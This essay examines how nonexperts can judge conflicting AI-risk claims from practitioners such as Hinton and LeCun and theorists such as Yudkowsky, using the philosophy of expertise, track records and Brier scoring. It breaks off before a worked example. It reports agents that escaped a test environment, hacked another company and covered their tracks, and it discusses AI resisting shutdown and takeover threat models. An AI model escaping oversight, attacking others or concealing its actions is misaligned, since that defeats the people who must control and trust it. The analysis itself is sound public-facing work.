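# How nonexperts should weigh AI risk arguments from theorists and practitioners

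## Two kinds of expert and a listener who cannot check them

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could wipe out humanity. Most people who need a view in order to vote, regulate or choose a career cannot check the technical claims on either side, so they have to decide whom to believe and how much. Plato raised the same kind of problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Philosophers now treat this problem as part of the study of expertise, and their work supplies most of the tests that a listener can apply to the dispute over AI.

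A typical example of that dispute appeared in mid-September 2026, days after the heads of several AI companies had warned of grave danger from their own technology. In *What are the top threats posed by AI and should you be worried?*, Max Zahn (2026) of ABC News asked outside analysts about a scenario in which AI escapes human control, seizes vital infrastructure and kills millions of people or everyone. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, gave the scenario some credence but stressed how uncertain it was. Sauvik Das, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, had yet to see a compelling argument that it could happen. Readers learned that two people with good university posts disagreed, but they had little means of telling which was right.

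### Who stands where

A practitioner designs, trains or deploys AI systems, or whatever technology is in question. A theorist argues about future systems mainly from concepts, models or mathematics and does not build them. In the autumn of 2026, the two sides of the argument did not line up with these two groups. If practitioners had all dismissed the danger and theorists had all warned of it, the listener would only have had to decide which kind of knowledge counts for more.

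Geoffrey Hinton is a practitioner whose work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI, won him a Nobel Prize in 2024. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), published on 20 November, quotes him as saying in an interview that there was "a significant chance" that AI could exterminate mankind. Yann LeCun is also a practitioner, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published on 1 October, that he was not worried about extinction "at all". Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips on which much of the industry depends. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he called predictions of doom "hurtful" on 23 September and said that every one of Hinton's predictions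 had been wrong.

The theorists are divided in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's first anniversary, 16 September 2026, reviews the year's events, including AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. The psychologist Steven Pinker, by contrast, has doubted such scenarios in print since 2018. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published on 23 November, criticizes "AI 2027", a forecast with an ending in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the forecast, puts the chance that AI extinguishes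 humanity between one in five and one in three.

Some practitioners warn about AI risk and others dismiss it, and theorists are divided in the same way. A listener who decides to trust "the people who build it" still has to choose between Hinton and LeCun.

The labels also fit the people better than they fit the claims. Hinton and LeCun are both practitioners, but their arguments about extinction are theoretical. Hinton spent his career building neural networks, but his claims about superintelligence concern machines that nobody has built. LeCun, who is still building AI at his own company, AMI Labs, dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction in Seoul on 12 October. According to Park Ji-eun's (2026) Korean report for iNews24, he argued that AI advances gradually and in many areas, so no superhuman system can appear suddenly. That may be true, but it is a general premise about how technology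 develops, and training a network does not by itself establish it.

Newspapers less often quote a third group, generalist forecasters, who have no special knowledge of a field but make predictions that someone later scores. Those with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments are called superforecasters. Generalist forecasters cannot claim to understand AI better than Hinton or Yudkowsky does, so any trust they deserve depends on their scores.

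### What they disagree about

In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) at MIRI summarize the argument that AI is dangerous. They first claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. They point out that Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against human professionals to never losing one. Similar progress in every field would produce superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and war. They argue that such a system would very probably pursue goals, that developers using anything like today's methods would very probably fail to give it the right ones, and that a system so much more capable than people would be lethal if it had the wrong goals.

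An AI would not need malice to get rid of people. In Hinton's version of the argument, which Ma (2026) reported in September in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, an AI may derive subgoals that lead it to do so. Resources and freedom from interference help with nearly any task, and people compete for those resources and interfere.

Sceptics mostly attack the idea of superintelligence itself. Pinker, quoted in Alexander's (2026) reply to him, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, objects that intelligence is not a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause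 Harm*, argues that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligent machine or knows whether one is possible, and that enlarging current language models will not be nearly enough. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, propose viewing AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, with effects just as large, rather than as a separate species.

Alexander replies that the argument doesn't need a mysterious quantity, because each generation of models outdoes the last on many skills at once and nobody has a good reason to place the ceiling just below the human level. GPT-3 made mistakes on sums that a small child can do, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. This is strong evidence against sceptics who relied on what the models of a given year could not do, but much weaker evidence about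 what goals a machine would have. The listener has the least evidence on this part of the argument, since a machine could surpass every mathematician alive and still do as its developers ask.

The incidents of summer 2026 show how little a nonexpert can check. A swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and tried to cover their tracks. LeCun says the agents followed their instructions exactly, inside enclosures that their owners had designed badly. An analyst in Zahn's report took the same events as a sign of how hard it is to make AI respect the aims of the people in charge of it. Anyone can understand both explanations, but judging between them requires knowing what the agents' instructions were, how the enclosure worked and how such systems behave elsewhere, and an ordinary reader knows none of this.

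### The novice's position

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard description of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagines a novice who cannot judge the disputed claims from personal knowledge of the field and who faces two putative experts who contradict each other. He asks whether the novice can ever be justified in trusting one of them more while still a novice.

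Experts can assess one another by comparing answers. A physicist, for example, can compare a colleague's answers with her own, or ask a third physicist whose answers she has already checked in that way. A novice has no answers of his own to compare, or none that he trusts enough to use. This rules out the natural habit of favouring whichever expert sounds sensible. If "sounds sensible" means "agrees with what I already suspected about AI", the novice is relying on his own suspicion and has learned nothing from the expert.

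Goldman compares a nonexpert listening to two experts to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses to a crime. The juror was not there, so he cannot check their stories against his own memory, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. The hope is that nonexperts can assess experts in a similar way, even though experts claim to know something rather than to have seen it.

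A novice is looking for expertise, but reputation is easier to see. For Goldman, an expert has a substantial body of true beliefs in some domain and the skill to reach true answers to new questions there. A reputed expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert. Grundmann notes in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that some geniuses go unrecognised and some charlatans enjoy great authority.

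Both philosophers add that an expert must meet an absolute standard as well as know more than the public. Grundmann gives the example of Franz Gall, the phrenologist, who judged character from the shape of the skull. Gall was never an expert on personality, however much he had studied skulls, because nobody can competently judge personality from them. Ptolemy, by contrast, was an expert astronomer in his day, even though schoolchildren now know things he did not.

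The case of Gall should worry anyone who listens to predictions about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and LeCun give opposite answers to whether a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. On Goldman's strict definition, a person who is largely wrong about the main questions of a domain is not an expert in it, so at most one of them is an expert on that question. Possibly neither is, if nobody can know the answer yet. Goldman also accepts a weaker sense of the word, which covers people who know the existing evidence and the opinions of others in the field, whether or not their own conclusions are true. Several people on each side of the AI dispute are experts in that sense, which is one reason the dispute is so hard for outsiders to follow.

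### Is a layperson's trust blind?

In two papers from 1985 and 1991, John Hardwig came close to saying that a novice can only pick an expert and hope. As Goldman reports him, Hardwig holds that a layperson relies on an expert blindly, because she lacks the expert's reasons. He thought she could still gain knowledge this way, as when a patient learns from her doctor what is wrong with her. But calling her trust "blind" suggests that she has no rational grounds for it.

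Goldman accepts the observation about missing reasons and extends it. The novice usually lacks some of the expert's premises, is badly placed to judge how well they support the conclusion, and does not know most of the objections that might defeat it. But Goldman denies that trust must therefore be blind. A listener who has none of the expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to think that the expert's are good, or that they are better than a rival's. This is because a novice can sometimes establish facts about the speakers. Someone who could not follow Hinton's technical work might discover that Hinton had been right about earlier developments when others were wrong, or that a critic of his had never answered a central objection.

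This seems right, but it establishes only that justified trust is possible. Goldman himself says that such reasons may be hard to find and that many novices will not have them. A general policy of believing people doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because nobody can accept both claims. This is so even if, as some philosophers hold, we may accept what anyone tells us unless we have grounds for doubt. The novice therefore needs evidence about the particular people speaking.

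### What a listener can go by

Goldman names five places to look for it, without claiming that the list is complete:

- The experts' arguments. A novice who cannot judge the premises can still notice that one side answers the other's points while its own go unanswered.
- Agreement from other experts. Numbers carry weight only so far as those others reached their opinions by partly separate routes.
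- Appraisals of the experts by third parties who know the field. Degrees, posts and professional accreditation are appraisals of this kind in a lasting form.
- Interests and biases. An expert who stands to gain from one answer may lie, or may lean towards that answer in all sincerity.
- Track records. Once events have settled an earlier question, anyone can see who had answered it correctly, and Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence that a novice can get.

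In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson turned similar ideas into a practical procedure for ordinary citizens with access to the web. Her main case was climate change. The first criterion is expertise, and Anderson ranks speakers from laypeople, through scientists trained in other subjects, up to active researchers and leaders in the field itself. The second is honesty, and its warning signs include conflicts of interest, past fraud and misleading quotation. The third is epistemic responsibility, which means that speakers hold themselves accountable to others who can check their claims. People fail it if they avoid peer review or keep repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Finally, the citizen asks whether the people who do well on these tests agree with one another.

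Anderson usefully adds conduct to Goldman's list, since outsiders can often see bad conduct. But her procedure as a whole suits climate science better than AI. Climatology is an established field whose leading researchers largely agree about the main point, so a citizen who identifies them has little left to work out. A citizen who does the same for AI will find that top-ranked experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree.

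Credentials settle little for the same reason. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same work, but *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that Hinton and Bengio warn of superintelligence while LeCun dismisses the danger. Hinton's Nobel Prize does not settle the disagreement, because it also honours his work on neural networks. On Goldman's account, established members of a field certify people who have mastered its methods and accept what it takes to be its basic facts. A prize for deep learning therefore reflects a judgement about deep learning, and there is no body of established experts on human extinction by AI who could certify anyone in that subject.

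A theorist's credentials can conflict with other experts' appraisals. Yudkowsky has no university degree, which would put him near the bottom of Anderson's ranking, yet Bengio, who belongs near the top, praised his book. Credentials can still help a listener judge whether a stranger is likely to understand how present systems work, but they don't help the listener choose between two people who both clearly understand this.

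According to the supplement, scientists in a mature field do not disagree like this about a machine they have made, so the split shows that AI is an immature field. It adds that this immaturity is not reassuring when companies are building ever more powerful systems. The inference to immaturity is fair, but it is a reason for less confidence on every side, including the confidence in the book's title. If nobody yet understands these systems well, a confident claim that everyone will die needs as much support as a confident claim that nobody will.

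A listener can start by splitting the claim that AI will destroy humanity into parts and asking who could be in a position to know about each one, rather than weighing whole people against each other. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years in all, said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks but rejected the prediction. Marcus wrote that Coxon could testify to what people inside those companies were thinking, but that other things he said lay outside his expertise. Separating claims this way is sound whatever one thinks of the prediction.

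Track records come next, because reading them takes the least knowledge of the field. The listener can also use them to test directly whether builders or outsiders have made better forecasts, both about earlier technologies and about AI. After that the listener can turn to the arguments, and then to the number of experts on each side, which means little until one knows how much they have copied one another. Interests and self-selection follow, since they can reduce the weight of anything an expert has said. The last step is to combine all of this into a single judgement.

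## Splitting the argument and finding who could know each part

Someone who says that AI is dangerous is usually making several claims at once, about what current systems do, how fast their capabilities will grow, whether more capable systems would pursue harmful aims and resist correction, and how companies and governments would respond. The overall probability of catastrophe depends on all of these. Someone well placed to judge one of them may be no better than a newspaper reader at judging another.

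For each claim, a listener can ask who would find out if they were wrong, and what people learn about it by building AI.

| Claim | Who gets feedback on it | What building experience adds |
|---|---|---|
| What current systems do | Developers, outside testers, heavy users and victims of incidents, often within days | A great deal, including knowledge of instructions, training and failures that the public never sees |
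| How fast capabilities will grow | Anyone who writes down a forecast for the next models; nobody yet for superintelligence | Early sight of unreleased results and of what each improvement cost, but little about where progress would stop |
| Whether more capable systems would pursue harmful aims and resist correction | Nobody, for systems far beyond present ones; researchers who test present models get partial feedback | Knowledge of how training shapes present behaviour, which may or may not carry over |
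| How companies and governments would respond | Officials, lawyers, historians and political analysts, slowly and from few cases | Knowledge of one's own employer, and almost nothing about legislatures |
| The overall probability of catastrophe | Nobody | Only what it adds on the other four claims |

### When experience teaches

Experience sometimes improves people's judgement and sometimes only makes them more confident. The psychologist Gary Klein had spent years studying fire commanders and others whose hunches were often excellent, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions that a professional's intuition must meet to deserve trust.

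The first condition is a regular environment, one with reliable cues to what is happening or will happen next. The second is a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Sick infants show early signs, and these nurses had learned them by seeing many cases. A trader who picks stocks fails the first condition, and practice cannot make up for that. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Larrick and Feiler link the two conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, writing that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is itself predictable.

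Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he made the hunches come true by infecting the patients himself.

The physician presumably felt sure of himself, but an observer would have learned nothing from his confidence. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is rather than how good it is, so a small amount of repetitive evidence can make someone very sure. A listener should therefore infer very little from LeCun's "zero concerns" about extinction, or from the certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

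Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had reached a similar view by comparing professions. He thought competence depends on five things, including knowledge of the subject and the nature of the task. He found skill among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly despite their experience. Auditors were on both lists, since an auditor may be excellent with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm.

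According to Shanteau, experts tend to do well when they judge things rather than behaviour, when similar cases recur, and when they can break a problem into parts and check the result afterwards. They tend to do badly when each case is unique, the object keeps changing, and they cannot agree on what they are looking at.

### Applying the tests to each claim

Claims about current systems do well on most of these tests. A developer who changes how a model is trained can soon see the effect and can repeat the trial many times. The main difficulty is that models keep changing, so a habit learned on one generation may mislead on the next. Developers' intuitions about the models they work on deserve a good deal of trust, as do those of outside testers with comparable practice. But it matters whether a developer worked on the system in question. OpenAI's own engineers were in a position to know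 why the 700 agents escaped, whereas LeCun, who offered an explanation, works at a different company.

Forecasts of capability do less well. New models arrive often, so anyone who predicts their performance soon learns whether they were right, but no forecast of superintelligence has yet been tested. Kahneman saw the same pattern among finance professionals and intelligence analysts. They get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but only late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones, so success with the short term makes them overconfident about the long term. An engineer who correctly guessed the abilities of the last three models could easily make this mistake, and so could a theorist who expected rapid progress and has lately seen a lot of it.

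Nobody has practice judging the aims of machines far more capable than people, because no such machines exist. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Their experience with other fires has not prepared them for this one, and AI developers may be in the same position.

The feedback practitioners get on this question may also mislead them, as the physician's did. People can switch off any system too weak to stop them, so we would see a long run of successful shutdowns whether advanced systems will always accept correction or will resist as soon as they can. An engineer who has never had trouble with an off switch has therefore learned little about a machine that could plan around it. Theorists are no better off, because if they were wrong, they would not have found out in a career spent reasoning about superintelligence.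 Experiments that test whether present models resist correction help both groups somewhat, and they help more as the models become more like the ones people fear.

Neither theorists nor practitioners can say much about how companies and governments will act. Kahneman and Klein class long-term political forecasting with predicting share prices, because outcomes in both are effectively unpredictable. Inside knowledge of AI companies, such as a former employee like Coxon has, doesn't let anyone predict what a legislature would do after a future disaster, and neither does a theory of rational agents. People who have studied how states handled earlier dangerous technologies are better placed to judge, though their forecasts deserve only modest trust.

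That leaves the overall probability, which people in the field call "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate it, so each figure reflects one person's judgement about events that have never occurred. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks it into four probabilities, but calls the task of putting numbers on them "daunting" and makes no prediction. The experts' guesses it lists range from 0% (LeCun) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky), with Hinton at about 50%.

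A simple calculation shows how people can end up so far apart. Suppose that a catastrophe through loss of control requires three things: machines come to surpass people by a wide margin (C), those machines pursue harmful aims and resist correction (A), and companies and governments fail to stop them (F). Then

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(A given C) × P(F given C and A).

Two people might both put C at 90% and F at 50%, while one puts A at 60% and the other puts it at 2%. Their totals would be 27% and 0.9%, a thirtyfold difference, even though they disagree only about the machines' aims. Experience has also taught people less about that component than about the others. The numbers in this example are invented, and other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse, would need their own terms. But a listener who hears two very different totals should ask which component produced the gap before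 asking who has better credentials.

A claim can be true even if it fails Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Those conditions apply to intuitions, which come without stated reasons, while an explicit argument can be sound even on a subject where nobody has had practice. An astronomer can predict an eclipse centuries from now because her theory correctly predicted many earlier ones. Since nobody has shown that their intuitions about superintelligence are reliable, the argument that advanced AI would have harmful aims has to rest on premises that other people can examine. A practitioner who finds the idea silly also needs to give reasons that others can examine.

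### Contributing, conversing and trespassing

Practitioners and theorists can each learn some of the other's subject, and listeners need a way to judge how much. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) drew a useful distinction from their fieldwork. A sociologist who studies physicists begins with no expertise in physics. After enough time among them, he may gain interactional expertise, which means he can hold a conversation that interests them and analyse what they do. He still lacks contributory expertise, the skill needed to do physics and add to the field.

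Neither kind of expertise requires a formal qualification. When fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, local farmers already knew a lot about how sheep and rainwater behaved there. In some respects they had more contributory expertise than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that the scientists needed enough interactional expertise to absorb what the farmers knew.

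On current systems, an engineer who trains AI models is in the farmers' position, whatever her degree. A theorist who has read the technical papers closely may be able to discuss them competently with her and use her results well, even without her practical experience. Likewise, when the subject is the aims of future machines, she lacks even interactional expertise if she cannot state the theorists' argument in a form they would accept. The most useful speakers for a novice are those who can discuss both subjects at this level, because somebody has to combine the two bodies of knowledge.

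Experience in one field can also count in a related one. Collins and Evans think the leader of a large scientific project should have contributed to a related science, but need not have worked in every science the project involves. They call this referred expertise. Hinton and LeCun can claim it for future AI to the extent that future AI resembles the networks they built, and experts dispute how close the resemblance will be. But Collins and Evans write that scientists in general have nothing special to offer on technical decisions outside their own specialisms, and should count as ordinary citizens there. That would apply to many people whom newspapers call AI experts.

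*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) describes experts who ignore such limits. They are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence, the skills to interpret it, or both. Linus Pauling, for example, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trespassing is hardest to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which draw on several fields. One of his examples is the cause of the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which involves geology, palaeontology and climatology. The overall probability of an AI catastrophe is also a hybridized question, so almost anyone who gives a confident figure for it is passing judgement on some field outside their expertise.

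Practitioners go beyond their expertise when they reason from how present models behave to what a superhuman machine would want. Theorists do so when they make confident claims about what happens inside today's networks or why a particular system failed. Both groups also do so when they predict politics.

Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer, and doubts that people are often entitled to any of them. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, and LeCun's dismissal of an AI takeover as science fiction comes close to this. The defence works against astrology, but people usually have to study a field seriously to know that it is empty. Another defence is that one's own evidence already settles the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this one, and anyone who uses it has to explain why informed people still disagree.

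The remaining defence is that one's skills carry over to the new subject. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. When the researchers changed the depth, boys who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster than the others. The lesson helped them because the physics was correct and well tested. Theorists could take encouragement from this result, since they also claim to offer principles that will still hold when the machines change, but nobody has tested a theory of superintelligent aims on a superintelligence.

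Theorists often accuse practitioners of trespassing on AI safety. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, has argued that skill in a branch of AI such as computer vision does not make someone an expert on AI safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. The comparison is only partly fair, because cybersecurity specialists have had plenty of feedback from a long record of attacks that worked and defences that failed. Perhaps nobody meets Ballantyne's standard for an expert on the aims of future machines. If so, practitioners who speak about those aims are at least not ignoring better-informed people.

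Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient than Ballantyne. They think that trespassers often have the relevant skills and evidence, but must also know whom to defer to and how. A theorist who talks about current systems can meet this requirement by taking seriously what the people who train them say. Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other field or stick to narrower claims, including conditional ones. For example, a theorist can responsibly say that if a machine pursues some goal without regard for people, it will have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. He should listen to the people who do the training about whether it will produce such a machine.

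### Are the makers less sure than the users?

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998), who had studied nuclear missile guidance, noticed that the people who produce the knowledge behind a technology are often quite uncertain about it. Uncertainty is lowest among those who are committed to the technology but only use or manage it, and it rises again among outsiders who distrust the technology or favour a rival. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users sit in a trough.

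Collins and Evans explain why the makers might have more doubts. Scientists at the centre of a controversy keep hearing one another's objections, while colleagues further out rely on summaries that leave out most of the difficulties. People who have to make a yes-or-no decision have little use for small uncertainties.

Some people in the AI dispute fit this pattern. Hinton, a maker, is worried, while Huang, who sells chips to the makers, scorns such warnings. LeCun doesn't fit, because he is a maker who isn't worried. Yudkowsky fits as a distrustful outsider, since he stands well outside the companies and has very little confidence that the technology will work as intended. He is nearly certain of the outcome, but that certainty is about a forecast, which MacKenzie's pattern does not cover.

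A survey allows a rough test on more people. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

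People in industry do not seem to have been less certain than academics, since their average answers were further from the neutral 3. On the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, industry averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27. On the statement that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly, the averages were 2.71 and 2.93. The safety researchers were much further from neutral on both, at 1.57 and 1.29.

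This is weak evidence against the trough. An average near 3 may come from people who are unsure or from confident people who disagree with each other. The groups were also tiny. The safety researchers' averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests that there were only seven of them, and the industry averages look like those of 14 people. Many engineers in industry also build products on models that other companies trained, which makes them users in MacKenzie's sense. A listener who hears that a speaker "works in AI" should find out whether the speaker develops models or only uses them.

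### Have the sceptics met the argument?

Field found that experts' opinions form two clusters. In the first, people regard AI as a controllable tool. Those who expect future AIs to have no goals of their own also tend to think the risks are overstated and that people can always turn an AI off. In the second, people regard AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect it to develop drives for self-preservation, and think researchers should worry. These are correlations between answers, so they don't show that experts fall into two separate camps with few people in between.

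Many respondents held opinions from both clusters. Field reports that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the detailed results give 77%), yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can think that others exaggerate the risk and that it is still well worth working on. The 78% therefore doesn't measure how many experts expect a catastrophe.

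Field gathered these answers before February 2025, and some now look less plausible. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific and mathematical research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce it, and such low agreement looks harder to justify since the Navier–Stokes result.

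His most important finding for a novice is about instrumental convergence, the technical term for the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals such as self-preservation. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 63% had at most heard of it, and about 16% knew a little. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

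Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the argument. Some of his figures are consistent with this. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. If Field is right, a listener should give less weight to what many AI researchers think about the aims of future machines.

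Alternatively, people who already find the danger plausible may go on to read about it and so learn the vocabulary. Yudkowsky coined one of the four safety terms in the survey, "coherent extrapolated volition", and only 8% knew it well or fairly well. Similarly, people who can define "transubstantiation" are probably more likely than others to be Catholic, but this is not evidence that the doctrine is true.

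Several of Field's results count against ignorance as the main explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, though only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so some must have known the idea without knowing the term. Academics and people in industry were also fairly close to the safety researchers on that statement. Some respondents had met the argument and were not persuaded. Among those who knew the term well, 29% still expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

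Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: an excerpt on AI safety by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly moved, and no reading had a clear effect. If sceptics doubted the risk only because they had not encountered the argument, one would expect reading it to change some minds. However, each passage took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. The experiment shows that brief exposure to the argument does little, but it did not test the effect of longer study, such as a month spent on the subject.

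Both explanations are probably true of some people, and one survey cannot separate them. Researchers would have to follow people from before they studied the arguments until well afterwards. They would also need a better sample, because nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not reply, and he acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The most concerned respondents had gaps in their knowledge too, as they knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning methods.

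A novice can do better by checking what each sceptic objects to. Field asked his respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that people expect AGI to become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in the movies. This doesn't challenge the argument from instrumental convergence, which requires neither consciousness nor hostility. Another wrote that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. This does challenge a premise of the argument, though it may be wrong or may not hold for later systems, so a novice has more reason to listen to this respondent.

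## How to read a track record

One objection to judging an expert by her past successes is that a novice who can't tell whether her current claims are true seems no better able to judge the ones she made ten years ago.

Goldman replies that a claim can be beyond a novice at one time and easy for him to judge at another. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today only people who can do the astronomy can judge it, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking at the sky. Goldman calls a claim esoteric while only experts can judge it and exoteric once outsiders can too. If someone repeatedly makes claims that are esoteric at the time and later prove true, a novice can infer that she has a way of knowing such things that he lacks, even if he never finds out what it is.

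Goldman adds that luck is a poor explanation for success when there were many possible answers. A doctor who cures a patient has picked one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a workable series of steps among indefinitely many. Public predictions about AI are often yes-or-no, and people can get those right by guessing, so a novice needs many of them to judge a track record.

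Once novices have verified a few experts, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train and the colleagues they vouch for. This works for claims about current AI systems, where events have tested many people's claims, but not for claims about the aims of superintelligent machines.

### When everyone can see the records

In *Track Records*, Huang describes two difficulties that philosophers usually raise about this method. Laypeople have little access to what an expert used to believe, since only a fraction of it is published, and they often can't tell which of the published beliefs were correct. Goldman's reply resolves the second difficulty only for claims that events have settled. A common way to avoid both difficulties is for laypeople to trust the experts whom other experts most respect. Huang argues that this approach can fail even if every record is public and correctly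 scored.

In her computer model, a community of scientists tries to work out how often a coin lands heads. The six possible answers run from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their beliefs, some with larger errors than others. Everyone can see how well everyone else has predicted the tosses so far. In one version the scientists form their beliefs alone, and in the other each also moves their beliefs towards the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records.

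The scientists who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate, on average, than those who worked alone. The community also became much worse at recognising its most accurate members. In the early rounds some scientists had good records by luck, and their colleagues copied them. Longer records could have exposed the mistake, but by then opinions had converged, and it is hard to tell from a run of coin tosses whether an estimate of 70% for heads is better than one of 72%. Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made the scientists wait 50 tosses before consulting anyone, and less when she had half of them choose their informants at random.

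The model gives a novice reason to distrust a reputation that rests on one or two early successes, since much of that reputation may come from people who deferred to the same lucky call. It doesn't discredit track records in general, because simulated coin-tossers differ greatly from AI researchers and, in the version without copying, the records did come to identify the accurate scientists.

### Scoring a forecaster

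To check a forecaster, a novice should first collect all her dated predictions from some period or publication, not just the ones that people quote. Before looking up any outcomes, he should write down what would count as each prediction coming true. He can then score the predictions and compare the result with what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions. Predictions with stated probabilities are by far the most useful, because if a forecaster only said that something was "likely", the novice has to guess what number she had in mind.

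The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that his colleagues had argued for over half a century about how to grade forecasts. For N yes-or-no questions, let pᵢ be the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and let oᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

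Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Aldous (2021) points out in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that some tournaments publish a version twice as large, so two published scores are directly comparable only if they use the same scale.

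Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to be honest. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show that the plain distance can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance. Her expected distance from the outcome is 0.48 if she says 60%, but only 0.40 if she says 100%. With squared distances, her expected score is 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.40 if she says 100%, so she does best by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

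Here are two invented forecasters, A and B, on five questions.

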